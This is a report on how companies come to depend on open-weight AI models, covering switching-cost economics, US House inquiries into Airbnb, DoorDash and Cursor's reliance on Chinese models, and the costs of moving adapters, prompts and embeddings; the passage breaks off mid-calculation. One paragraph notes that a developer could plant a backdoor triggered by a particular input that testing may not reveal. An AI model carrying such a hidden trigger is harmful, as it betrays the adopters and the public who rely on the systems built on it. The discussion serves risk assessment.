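# Lock-in and strategic dependence from open-weight AI models in infrastructure

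## What open-weight models are and how dependence on them can form

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers in China, the United States, France and elsewhere publish such models, and companies and public bodies build systems on them. Moving a working system to a different model takes money and time, so its builder may come to depend on the model's developer, and perhaps on the government that regulates that developer. Companies, legislators and researchers disagree about the extent of this dependence and about whether open weights cause or reduce it.

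A language model's parameters, called weights, are numbers. The model converts text into numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Training is the expensive part. The developer adjusts the weights using vast quantities of text to improve the predictions, then adjusts them further so that the model follows instructions and declines certain requests. The trained weights are stored in a set of files. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has about 235 billion weights.

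With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers. Users send requests over the internet, through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), and the provider sets the price, the permitted uses and the conditions of access. Holders of open weights can run the model on any machine with enough capacity, "outside the bounds of the developer's app" (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). One model can come in both forms. Alibaba, for example, publishes Qwen weights and also charges customers for running Qwen on its cloud (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*). A company that uses the cloud version is using a hosted model, even if it could have downloaded the weights.

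A download seldom includes the training text or the full training code, and it gives users no claim on later versions. Because users cannot reproduce the model from scratch, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open-source". Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, count a model as fully open only if everything used to produce it, including texts, datasets, other weights and computations, is public and free of proprietary parts. With a handful of graphics processors, they built a small, fully open model that reorders search results. They concede that they cannot match the leading laboratories across general reasoning and coding, so fully open AI is probably not yet a substitute for the strongest open-weight models.

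### How an adopter commits itself

Marlow Grid Services, a hypothetical company, sorts fault reports for an electricity network. It wants a model to read each report, look up the equipment involved and draft a work order.

Marlow begins by downloading a base model, the model it will customise. Abandoning the model at this point takes little more than deleting the files. But Marlow needs processors with enough memory and software that supports the model's design, and it chooses both to suit the model it has picked. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, makes the general point that open weights replace API fees with spending on computing, engineering, maintenance and evaluation. Marlow also accepts a licence, which covers this release and perhaps not the next. Terms do change. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba restricted some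 of its Qwen2.5 models in 2024, then released Qwen3 in 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

The adopter then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the adopter's own data. Marlow supplies several thousand old fault reports with the correct work orders, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. The result is a derived model, a term that also covers models made by merging or compressing others. Many adopters train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters that fits one particular base model. If Marlow switches to a different base model, it can reuse the old reports but not the altered weights, and it cannot recover the weeks of trial and error spent producing them.

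Marlow then connects the model to its equipment database and its ticketing system. The model has to produce requests in a format that the ticketing system accepts, and engineers reword its instructions until it does so reliably. In the process, they learn which reports it handles badly and which phrasings help, but they don't write most of this down. Xu and colleagues describe this as tacit expertise about one model family, including its strengths, its failure modes, and the most effective ways to adapt it.

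Testing adds a different kind of commitment. Marlow measures how often a draft would send a crew to the wrong substation. Marlow could reuse the test questions for another model but would need new results. If the network operator approved the system based on the original results, changing the base model would reopen that approval.

Finally the system goes into service. Dispatchers learn when to trust a draft and when to check it. Other software starts to read the work orders, and staff forget the manual procedure. Marlow can use the daily corrections in the next round of fine-tuning. That round will go faster on the same model family than on an unfamiliar one. To switch now, Marlow would have to run two systems side by side until dispatchers trust the new one as much as the old one.

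### Switching costs, lock-in and strategic dependence

Everything that Marlow would have to spend in money, time and lost quality to replace its model is its switching cost. It will move only if the gain exceeds that cost. Suppose a better model would save *g* a year for *T* years, and Marlow discounts future money at a rate *r*. The gain is worth

*G* = *g*/(1 + *r*) + *g*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *g*/(1 + *r*)ᵀ

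today, and Marlow stays as long as *G* is smaller than the switching cost *S*. With savings of €60,000 a year for three years and a rate of 10%, *G* comes to about €149,000. If switching costs €160,000, Marlow stays. A fourth year of savings would lift *G* to about €190,000, and Marlow would go. The time horizon therefore matters a good deal, and in a field where new models appear every few weeks an adopter may doubt that any one replacement will stay ahead for long.

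Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep an adopter with a supplier it would otherwise leave. In the formula, *G* is above zero but below *S*. An adopter with no better alternative is not locked in. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the economics, adds that lock-in is "seldom absolute", since any adopter will switch for a large enough gain. It also describes how lock-in encourages suppliers to offer a low price to win the buyer, then charge a high one once leaving has become expensive. This pattern fits open weights poorly, because nobody can raise the price of a file that Marlow already has. A supplier would have to charge the higher price for something Marlow still needs to obtain, such as an improved version, hosting or support.

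Xu and colleagues show how lock-in could arise without a contract or technical barrier. In their two-period model, an adopter first customises a developer's model to some quality *Q*. A rival model with the same capability and fee then appears. Experience with the old family divides the cost of adapting it again by 1 + *kQ*, where *k* measures how much the adopter learns about that family through use. Public tools and configurations that the adopter can reuse after moving divide the cost of adapting the rival by 1 + *η*, where *η* measures the first developer's openness. The adopter stays when *kQ* is at least as large as *η*. If *k* is 0.1 and *η* is 0.5, an adopter that reached a quality of 4 leaves and one that reached 6 stays.

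Openness makes the first customisation cheaper, which raises *Q* and ties the adopter in, but it also makes leaving cheaper. The theory assumes a developer that charges for running its model and includes no measured value of *k*, so it is little help in estimating how common the effect is.

Hosted models have the same protection, and possibly more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models. Between May and September 2025, closed models (those whose developers keep the weights) handled about 80% of the text there. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (the pieces of text by which providers measure usage), against $0.23 for open models with about 90% of their performance. The paper interprets the premium as payment for reliability, integration and avoiding migration. That may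 explain part of it, but changing models on OpenRouter is fairly easy, and the 10% gap in performance can decide whether a hard task succeeds, so some of these customers were perhaps just buying the better product.

Strategic dependence means relying on a foreign or single supplier for something important that the adopter could not replace quickly if supply stopped. It differs from lock-in, which is the expense and effort of leaving by choice. Marlow might be thoroughly locked in and still be safe, since its copy keeps running while it looks for something better. A competitor that calls a hosted model through a thin layer of software could switch in an afternoon, but would still be in trouble if the provider cut it off and no comparable model were available.

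### Can a whole market get stuck?

Economists have debated since the 1980s whether such costs can lock an entire market into a poor choice. They call the general phenomenon path dependence, meaning that the outcome of a process depends on the order of early events, some of them accidental.

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, described in David (1985), *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The layout emerged in the 1870s from attempts to stop typebars jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and newer designs soon removed the jamming problem. But touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers adapted it to QWERTY. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. David names three ingredients: parts that must fit one another, costs that fall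 as more people use the same system, and investments that are hard to reverse. Marlow's project contains some of each. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so rival firms adopted QWERTY, and typists became tied to the layout but not to Remington, the company that first sold it. Adopters of an AI model could likewise become tied to a request format that many developers support.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) formalizes the mechanism in a model where each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next adopter. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces payoffs from a later version of the model. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 19 to one who arrives after ninety others. Technology B starts at 4 but reaches 31. Each newcomer picks A because it is worth more at that moment, so B never gains the users that would have made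 it the better choice for everyone.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), object that this proves much less than it seems to. They separate three cases. In the first, history matters but does no harm. In the second, a choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known better when they made it. In the third, people knew of a better and feasible option and still failed to take it. They count only the third as a market failure, and they think it is rare, since the owner of technology B can foresee the payoff of 31, sell to early users at a loss and recover the money later. According to Puffert, they also showed that the evidence for a greatly superior keyboard came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent. Puffert replies that buyers of new and unproven products usually lack the foresight the objection requires,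 and that path dependence also determines who wins and who loses, even where total efficiency does not suffer.

Open-weight models fit Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy rather well. Several developers give away models that they spent heavily to produce, which is a generous introductory offer, and an adopter can try the rivals side by side before it commits. The fit is weakest on foresight, because no adopter knows which developer will still be publishing good weights in three years. Their test also looks at the costs that the parties weigh, and Marlow may choose sensibly for itself without considering what happens if every grid contractor in the country has picked the same foreign supplier. A government might reasonably worry about the combined effect of such choices, but by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard it would still have to name a better arrangement that costs less than the risk it removes.

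### Four things to depend on

People disagree about whether open-weight models cure dependence or create a new form of it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 organisations had signed by August 3, says that open weights help assure customers that they will not be locked into one provider or lose the capabilities they build. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, two US House chairmen warn of consequences "well beyond ordinary software adoption preferences" as Chinese open-weight models spread. The two sides do not dispute each other's facts. The chairmen accept, in the House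 Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that such models can offer competitive capabilities at lower cost, and Kostanyan treats the Chinese lead in open weights as a reason for other economies to build their own.

Part of the disagreement arises because people conflate several things an adopter may depend on. Its copy of the model is the most secure of these. Özcan and colleagues stress that developers cannot recall published weights, and a copy on Marlow's own machines keeps working if the developer closes or the developer's government turns hostile. Customers of a hosted model lack this protection. Lin and colleagues note that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for everyone after a US government directive.

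A copy that was excellent when Marlow installed it will fall behind, and the developer has no obligation to publish a successor on the same terms, or at all. Marlow could keep training its copy, but it could not change the original data mixture or the model's architecture without material that the developer never released. Lin and colleagues call this a "dead end" for organisations whose plans depend on customising successive releases.

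Marlow also depends on the software and processors that run the model, and perhaps on a cloud service. These may come from companies with no connection to the model's developer, in a different country and under different export rules. An adopter could replace a Chinese model with an American one without changing this dependence. If the model and the equipment come from the same supplier, replacing either is harder.

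The last object is the behaviour that training put into the weights. Lin and colleagues give the example of a Chinese model that may deny the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Any developer could also, in principle, plant a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular input triggers. Marlow's derived model may inherit both. Further training can correct the faults that testers know to look for, but passing those tests does not establish that the model has no other faults. Disconnecting the machine from the internet stops data from flowing back to the developer but does not change the trained behaviour.

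## How Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor came to rely on Chinese models

Companies rarely publish how long they would need to replace an AI model. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model and almost no time to replace most of the others. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republicans who chair the committees, published the figures on 20 November 2026 in *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The report also covers Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

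The House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) opened their inquiry in late April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and wrote to DoorDash at the end of July. According to the chairmen's foreword to the report, they requested documents and briefings and reviewed written responses and internal evaluation records. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test* points out that the letter to DoorDash was not a subpoena, so the company was not legally bound to answer it.

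These accounts come from the companies themselves, which were answering legislators who disapproved of their use of Chinese models. It is hard to guess which way the accounts might be biased, because a company could understate how long it would take to replace a model in order to look prudent, or overstate it to make a ban look expensive. The chairmen call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and all three were already publicly known to use Chinese models when the letters went out. The cases can therefore help explain how reliance develops, but they don't show how common it is.

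### Airbnb's support desk

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said in 2025 that the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on a service provider's infrastructure in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

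If a person needed three minutes to write each summary, a day's worth would take 12,500 hours. Airbnb would struggle without a model to do this, but not necessarily without Qwen. It presumably still has the support records it used for fine-tuning and could train a rival model on them, much as Marlow could reuse its old fault reports. Judging by what the two systems do, the summariser is probably easier to replace than the assistant, since staff can compare two summaries of the same call before any guest is affected. Press accounts of the report give no replacement time for either.

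### DoorDash's 25 model families

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese companies, according to Bot Mutiny. The company had approved 25 Chinese model families and put them to what it called "non-trivial" use, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 to run.

The threshold for counting a family is low. If all twenty-five only just reached it, the total would be $125,000, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size, though the true total could be far higher. A family that one team uses for a minor internal tool also counts the same as one that a core service depends on, so the count is better evidence of how widely DoorDash's engineers have tried Chinese models than of how much the company needs them.

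In July 2026 DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang publicly described an internal code-review system that sends harder tasks to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the committees' letter to DoorDash, the company said this system cost less than its predecessor, which used two Anthropic models, and beat it on an internal benchmark called DashBench.

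DoorDash had already swapped models in its code reviewer once, and it had a benchmark ready for scoring the next candidate. It could probably switch the reviewer to another model almost immediately, though the company has not said so publicly.

### Why one model might take six months

The slow case, at six months, is a single model "embedded in a larger system". Neither Bot Mutiny nor IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) identifies the model or the system, so the reason it takes that long has to be inferred from how such systems generally work.

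The most likely explanation is that other software depends on the model's output. When an engineer reads a model's comments on a piece of code, a replacement can phrase them differently without causing trouble, but software tolerates such changes less well. Suppose, for illustration, that DoorDash uses a model to turn each restaurant's menu into a list of numbers, and that a second program is trained on those lists to choose which restaurants to show a customer. A new model would produce different numbers for the same menu. Choosing that model might take an afternoon, but DoorDash would then have to recompute every list, retrain the second program and test the two together on real orders, perhaps in one city at a time.

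Fine-tuning could add to the delay, as could an internal approval that applies only to the tested version. Some of the six months may also be spent waiting for engineers who understand the system but have other work. DoorDash's "up to" six months is an estimated upper limit, and nobody has reported that the company carried out the replacement and timed it.

How much a six-month delay matters depends on why DoorDash has to move. If Moonshot or Alibaba stopped publishing models tomorrow, the copy on DoorDash's servers would keep working, and six months would be plenty of time to find a replacement. The delay becomes a problem if DoorDash has to stop using the copy it has. The committees' letter lists what might make continued use unacceptable: new intelligence, legal restrictions, or a material change in the developer's risk profile. A legal restriction would most likely come from the US government.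 According to the same letter, the Treasury Secretary had raised possible sanctions or trade restrictions on Chinese firms that extract American AI capabilities on an industrial scale. DoorDash's most pressing risk may therefore be the US government's reaction to Chinese models, at least until someone finds a serious fault in the weights.

### Composer 2 and the customers who did not know

Anysphere's case differs because the company built a Chinese model into a product it sold under its own name. In March 2026, it launched Composer 2, a coding model, without saying that the model was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

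A developer known as Fynn discovered within hours of the launch that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how Fynn routed Cursor's internet traffic through a local debugging server and found a model identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5" in an outgoing request. Cursor's staff confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that leaving it out of the announcement had been a mistake. Fynn noted that the previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well. Customers might not have learned about the Chinese model if Cursor had done so before the launch.

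The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published after the discovery, names the base model and explains the choice. The team compared candidates that included Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 from Zhipu and DeepSeek V3.2, all of them Chinese. Kimi answered 83.2% of questions correctly on a test of coding knowledge, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did better at keeping track of edits to a file and at predicting the text of Cursor's own code. The team judged that all three performed "quite well", and picked Kimi partly because it ran efficiently on Cursor's infrastructure. At that point Anysphere could have chosen another base without losing much.

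Cursor then trained Kimi further, first on a large body of code and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. On CursorBench, the company's set of tasks from real coding sessions, Kimi scored 36.0 and the finished Composer 2 scored 61.3. Cursor's Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

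Most of the work was Anysphere's, so Moonshot contributed less to the product than the phrase "built on Kimi" suggests. But the results of that work are stored in Kimi's altered weights, and Anysphere could not transfer them to GLM-5. It could reuse the training tasks, the simulated coding environments and the benchmark, but it would have to pay for most of the computing again. Adding more to a base model therefore reduces the foreign share of the product but makes the base more expensive to replace.

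Anysphere found an alternative that few companies could copy. In June it announced that it was training a model with at least 1.5 trillion parameters from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, on more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. SpaceX was then buying the company for $60 billion in stock. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*), less than four months after Composer 2.

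Even so, having an alternative did not end the use of Chinese models. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) says the chairmen reported in November that Anysphere "plans to explore phasing out" such models because of geopolitical risk. That is a weak commitment, and it leaves unclear whether the obstacle is cost, quality or priorities.

A business that writes its software with Composer 2 is using a hosted model, so it has no copy to fall back on if Anysphere withdraws the product. But if Anysphere changes the base model, Anysphere does the retraining, and the business may notice only that some answers have changed.

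Customers could not manage the risks of using a model based on Kimi if they did not know that Composer 2 was one. A contractor that had promised a client to avoid Chinese models could have broken the promise without knowing it. A security team would have had no reason to test Composer 2 for faults that researchers had found in Kimi. If the US government restricted models derived from Kimi, customers would first have to find out whether they used one. A survey asking which models they used would not help, because they would only know to answer "Cursor". Nobody knows how many other products are based on models that their customers don't know about. An outsider discovered Composer 2's link to Kimi because Cursor left a revealing name where customers' computers could read it.

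### Dependence without a contract

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had not paid any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. By contrast, Moonshot said in a post that Anysphere's Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

Airbnb uses Qwen without a contract with Alibaba, so Alibaba has no subscription to cancel or renewal to refuse. Alibaba also has not promised Airbnb repairs, advance notice of changes or a next version. Airbnb still depends on Qwen, because removing it would hurt, but Alibaba has much less leverage than an ordinary supplier because it cannot take the model away.

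This kind of dependence also barely shows up in financial accounts. When Airbnb runs Qwen, it pays for American servers and its own engineers' time, and Alibaba receives nothing. An analyst adding up American companies' payments to Chinese AI developers would record zero for Airbnb, which uses Qwen hundreds of thousands of times a day. According to IANS, the committees also concluded that spending can be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

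Measuring reliance by the cost of running each model would help, but it would also be biased, because it would understate reliance on cheaper models. At OpenRouter's 2025 prices, a company that moved a job from a closed American model to an open Chinese one would cut its spending on that job by almost 90% while relying more on Chinese models. Cost is also a poor guide to how hard a model is to replace. A model that costs $5,000 to run could take six months to replace if enough other software depends on it.

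The committees' letter to DoorDash asked for the number of requests and tokens that each Chinese model processed, by month and business function, and for any plan to suspend or replace it. Those records would measure dependence much better than a dollar total. The published findings for DoorDash, as Bot Mutiny and IANS relay them, consist mainly of the number of model families and the two replacement times.

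### How well the evidence supports the chairmen

The chairmen's conclusions are much more alarming than the figures. The headline of the press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted", and the foreword compares the models to Huawei's network equipment. The companies' answers give some evidence of how hard it would be to stop using the models, but they cannot establish what the Chinese government intends.

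In the foreword, the chairmen write that replacing products derived from Chinese models "can take months of work". DoorDash's slow case supports this, and Composer 2 probably does too. But DoorDash also said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairmen's claim is therefore true as worded, but it doesn't describe the typical case at DoorDash, the only one of the three companies for which press accounts give a replacement time.

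The chairmen also warn that models that are cheap to adopt can become expensive once companies depend on them. They point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms could well affect Airbnb and DoorDash when they want a newer version, though neither had paid a Chinese developer anything by November 2026.

The chairmen's position on data security changed during the inquiry. In their April letter to Airbnb, they focused on the danger of sending customers' information to a Chinese provider through an API. Airbnb's models turned out to run in the United States, and the committees accepted that running models there substantially reduces the risk of data going directly to China. In July they told DoorDash that open weights "may mitigate certain data governance and vendor dependency risks". They also recognised that companies use Chinese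 models partly to avoid relying on a handful of closed providers.

A DoorDash spokesperson said the company supported American leadership in AI and wanted the technology to benefit the wider economy, not just the largest companies, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026). The statement is a defence of using cheaper models and does not address what would happen if DoorDash had to remove them.

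The cases also provide little evidence about critical infrastructure. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that "companies and utilities" will ignore security to cut costs, but none of the three companies is a utility. A work order that sends a crew to the wrong substation does much more damage than a poor summary of a complaint about a holiday flat. An electricity operator might also need far longer than DoorDash to approve a replacement model.

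The chairmen's complaint about the lack of American alternatives is better supported. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model placed tenth in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. DoorDash tried models from at least six Chinese developers, so it depends little on any one of them, and Anysphere also had more than one workable base model. But all six of those developers, and all three base models that Cursor's team named, come under the same government, so spreading risk across these companies still leaves all of it in one country.

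This makes DoorDash's estimate of "almost immediately" harder to interpret. Moving from one Chinese model to another in a day would show that switching is easy, but it wouldn't reduce dependence on China. Moving to an American model would reduce it, but might mean higher bills or worse results, and the published estimate covers only how long a switch would take.

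## What it takes to move a customised system to another model

Ben Turtel, who runs an AI startup, denies in *Flooding the AI Frontier* that language models lock anyone in. He points out that choosing Linux over Windows once meant rewriting nearly everything. Language models all accept and produce ordinary language, so different models can process the same prompt (the text an application sends to a model). With a service like OpenRouter, a developer can often swap models by changing one parameter in the code.

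This is close to the truth for a large class of applications. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched the code-hosting site GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and examined the files in 3,931 of those changes. About 78% of the applications only sent prompts, and the median one needed six new lines of code.

The others needed more, with a median of 63 lines of code for agents (which let a model operate other software), 155 for systems that search a document store before answering, and 693 for systems with a fine-tuned model. The last figure is rough because only 62 of the applications were fine-tuned. Line counts also leave out the hours spent retraining a model. Most changes that named a new model stayed with the same provider, which is probably the easiest kind of move, and only 8% switched.

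Marlow, the hypothetical grid contractor, has an adapter, a document store and a link to its ticketing system. Changing Turtel's parameter would be enough to get replies from a new model, but most of the parts around the model would still need work.

### Adapters

The usual way to train an adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Each layer of a model multiplies a list of numbers *x*, called activations, by matrices of weights. LoRA leaves such a matrix, *W*₀, as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the output becomes

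*y* = (*W*₀ + *BA*)*x*

Suppose *W*₀ has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so Marlow trains 131,072 numbers for this matrix, less than 1% of the original. A whole adapter for the 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3 takes up only 35 megabytes, according to *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026).

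The adapter fits only a base model of the right shape. *BA* is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so Marlow cannot add it to one with 5120 rows. Shapes can change even between generations of one model family. Chen and colleagues compare Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24. In three quarters of the newer model's layers, Alibaba replaced standard attention with another kind that lacks some of the matrices the old adapter modified.

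Even when the shapes match, the adapter may stop working, because *A* multiplies activations that the base model produces. For example, a toy model with two activations might represent an urgent fault as *x* = (1, 0), and *A* might be the single row (1, 0). Then *Ax* = 1, and the adapter adds its correction. If the new model represents the same fault as (0, 1), *Ax* = 0 and the adapter adds no correction.

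Chen and colleagues measured this effect with 19 users' film collections. For each user, they trained an adapter for Qwen3-4B to predict which of 15 tags the user would give a film. They then loaded the adapters onto a later release with the same architecture but different weights. Average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and the new model mistagged 23% of the films that the old one had tagged correctly. The copied adapters were still more accurate than a generic one, which scored 44.5%.

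Several groups have tried to convert adapters instead of retraining them. An early method, PortLLM, attached the old adapter to the updated base. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Llama 3.1-8B further on four kinds of text in turn. The old adapter did worse on every updated version than on the original, though still better than no adapter. The paper's own method blends the old adapter with the change in the base model's weights, then fine-tunes the result. It restored the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives tested.

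ReLoRA handles updates to one base model, but an adopter that wants to leave a developer has to move to a different model family. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to transfer an adapter between families by finding the main directions in both models' weight matrices, aligning them and projecting the adapter from one model to the other. The method needs no training data and takes about 20 minutes. Xia, Liao and colleagues tested it on four small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and report an average gain of 0.848% over the unadapted models, compared with 0.976% for adapters trained directly on them.

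There was very little gain to recover, although the recovery looks almost full. The sixteen results listed in the paper also average about 0.67% for the transferred adapters and 1.32% for the trained ones, a wider gap than the one it reports. Training helped most with Llama on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where a directly trained adapter gained 7.69% and the transferred one gained 0.18%. An adapter that teaches a model something substantial, as Marlow's does, may transfer badly.

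Other methods have narrower uses or did worse. Xia and colleagues describe LoRA-X, which also avoids retraining but works only with specially designed adapters, mostly for image generators. Chen and colleagues used the published formulas of another method, LoRASuite, to move an adapter from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini scored 8.9% with the converted adapter and 26.3% with no adapter. They had to write the code themselves, which may partly explain the low score.

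An old adapter can also serve as a starting point for new training. In *GRAFT*, Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) took adapters for Qwen2.5 and fitted a linear map that converts the activations of Qwen2.5-VL, a sibling that also handles images, into those of the original. They then fine-tuned on ten text tasks. Average accuracy was 83.3%, against 82.2% for fresh adapters trained on the same data. The map works only if both models split text into tokens the same way and have matching layers, and models from different developers usually don't. The gain of about one point suggests that an adopter with good training data loses little by discarding the old adapter.

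Retraining takes little computing at this scale. In Xu and colleagues' example, retraining each adapter takes four hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. At an assumed rent of €2 an hour, Marlow would pay €8 per run, and a company with 2,000 adapters would pay €16,000. Staff time for preparing data, trying different settings and checking the results would cost Marlow far more.

### Prompts and tool calls

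An adopter can reuse a prompt's description of the task, but often has to change how the answer is requested. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, tested this at Amazon with 128,000 labelled examples from product listings. The models had to extract details such as a shirt's colour or a laptop's screen size. The team reused one prompt word for word on several models and compared it with versions that experts or an automated system had rewritten for each model.

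On Amazon's Nova Lite, the unchanged prompt scored 75.1 on F1, which combines the share of extracted details that were correct with the share of correct details that the model found. The experts' version scored 76.6 and the automated one 76.5. On the stronger Nova Premier, the experts' text-only prompt scored very slightly lower than the unchanged one. With product images as well as text, the experts' gain on Nova Lite rose to 2.3 points, but each item cost more than twice as much. An expert rewrite took about 60 person-days per model, a lot of work for such small gains. The automated system needed two days of human effort, but its prompts could be more expensive to run. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rewritten prompt raised the score by about half a point and more than tripled the cost per item.

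The gaps are larger in programming. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, searched for the best prompt for each of several models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Llama-3.1-70B solved 68.7% of the problems with the prompt found for GPT-5, against 79.5% with its own. OpenAI's o3 solved 92.3% with GPT-4o's prompt and 98.4% with its own. Their tool for translating prompts closed part of such gaps. When o3 was the new model, the tool improved results on SWE-Bench, a test of real software repairs, by 27% over reusing the old prompt.

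These gaps measure how much a better prompt could add after a switch, not how much the adopter loses by switching. A company that moves from GPT-4o to o3 and keeps its old prompt may still get better results than before.

Results from other tasks are mixed. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving prompts tuned for one of eleven models to another lowered accuracy on a logic test by an average of 1.4%. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found gains in 31 of 49 such moves and losses in 16. The prompt that helped its own model most worsened the performance of five others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that prompts cut down to their shortest working form usually transferred, but one made for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of the five other models. Close tuning to one model may therefore make a prompt less portable. Soft prompts, which use learned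 numbers in place of words, are an extreme case. Zhao, Gao and colleagues note in *Don't Start Over* that soft prompts become obsolete when the base model changes.

Models also differ in how reliably they follow rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested whether models kept to their instructions under pressure. Google's Gemma complied 97.1% of the time and Zhipu's GLM 93.8%, so an adopter that moved from Gemma to GLM would see violations more than double, from 2.9% to 6.2%. If one of Marlow's rules concerns which lines a crew may treat as dead, that increase matters much more than a one-point difference in F1.

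Tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software, leave less room for variation, because Marlow's ticketing system rejects a request with a missing field. Wang and colleagues point out that Llama 3 labels tool calls with a special role that GPT models lack. Kim found that some replacement models rejected a setting the old model had accepted, such as the limit on output length, so changing the model name in the code did not restore service.

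A problem with output format may be quick to fix, or it may rule a model out. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes both outcomes at Verint, which sells customer-service software. Verint needed answers in a fixed XML format, and rejected both of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models because they could not produce it consistently. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the team added correctly formatted examples to the prompt.

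### Stored embeddings

Marlow's system also uses embeddings to search old reports and equipment manuals. An embedding is a list of numbers that an embedding model computes for a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. This model is usually separate from the one that writes the answers. When they are separate, Marlow can replace the second and keep its stored embeddings, which supports Turtel's position.

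If Marlow replaces the embedding model, it has to recompute them all, because the old and new numbers are not comparable. Suppose the store holds 2 million documents of 1,500 tokens each, or 3 billion tokens. Open models on OpenRouter averaged $0.23 per million tokens in 2025. That probably overstates the price of embedding, since an embedding model doesn't generate any text. At that price the job costs

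3,000 × $0.23 = $690

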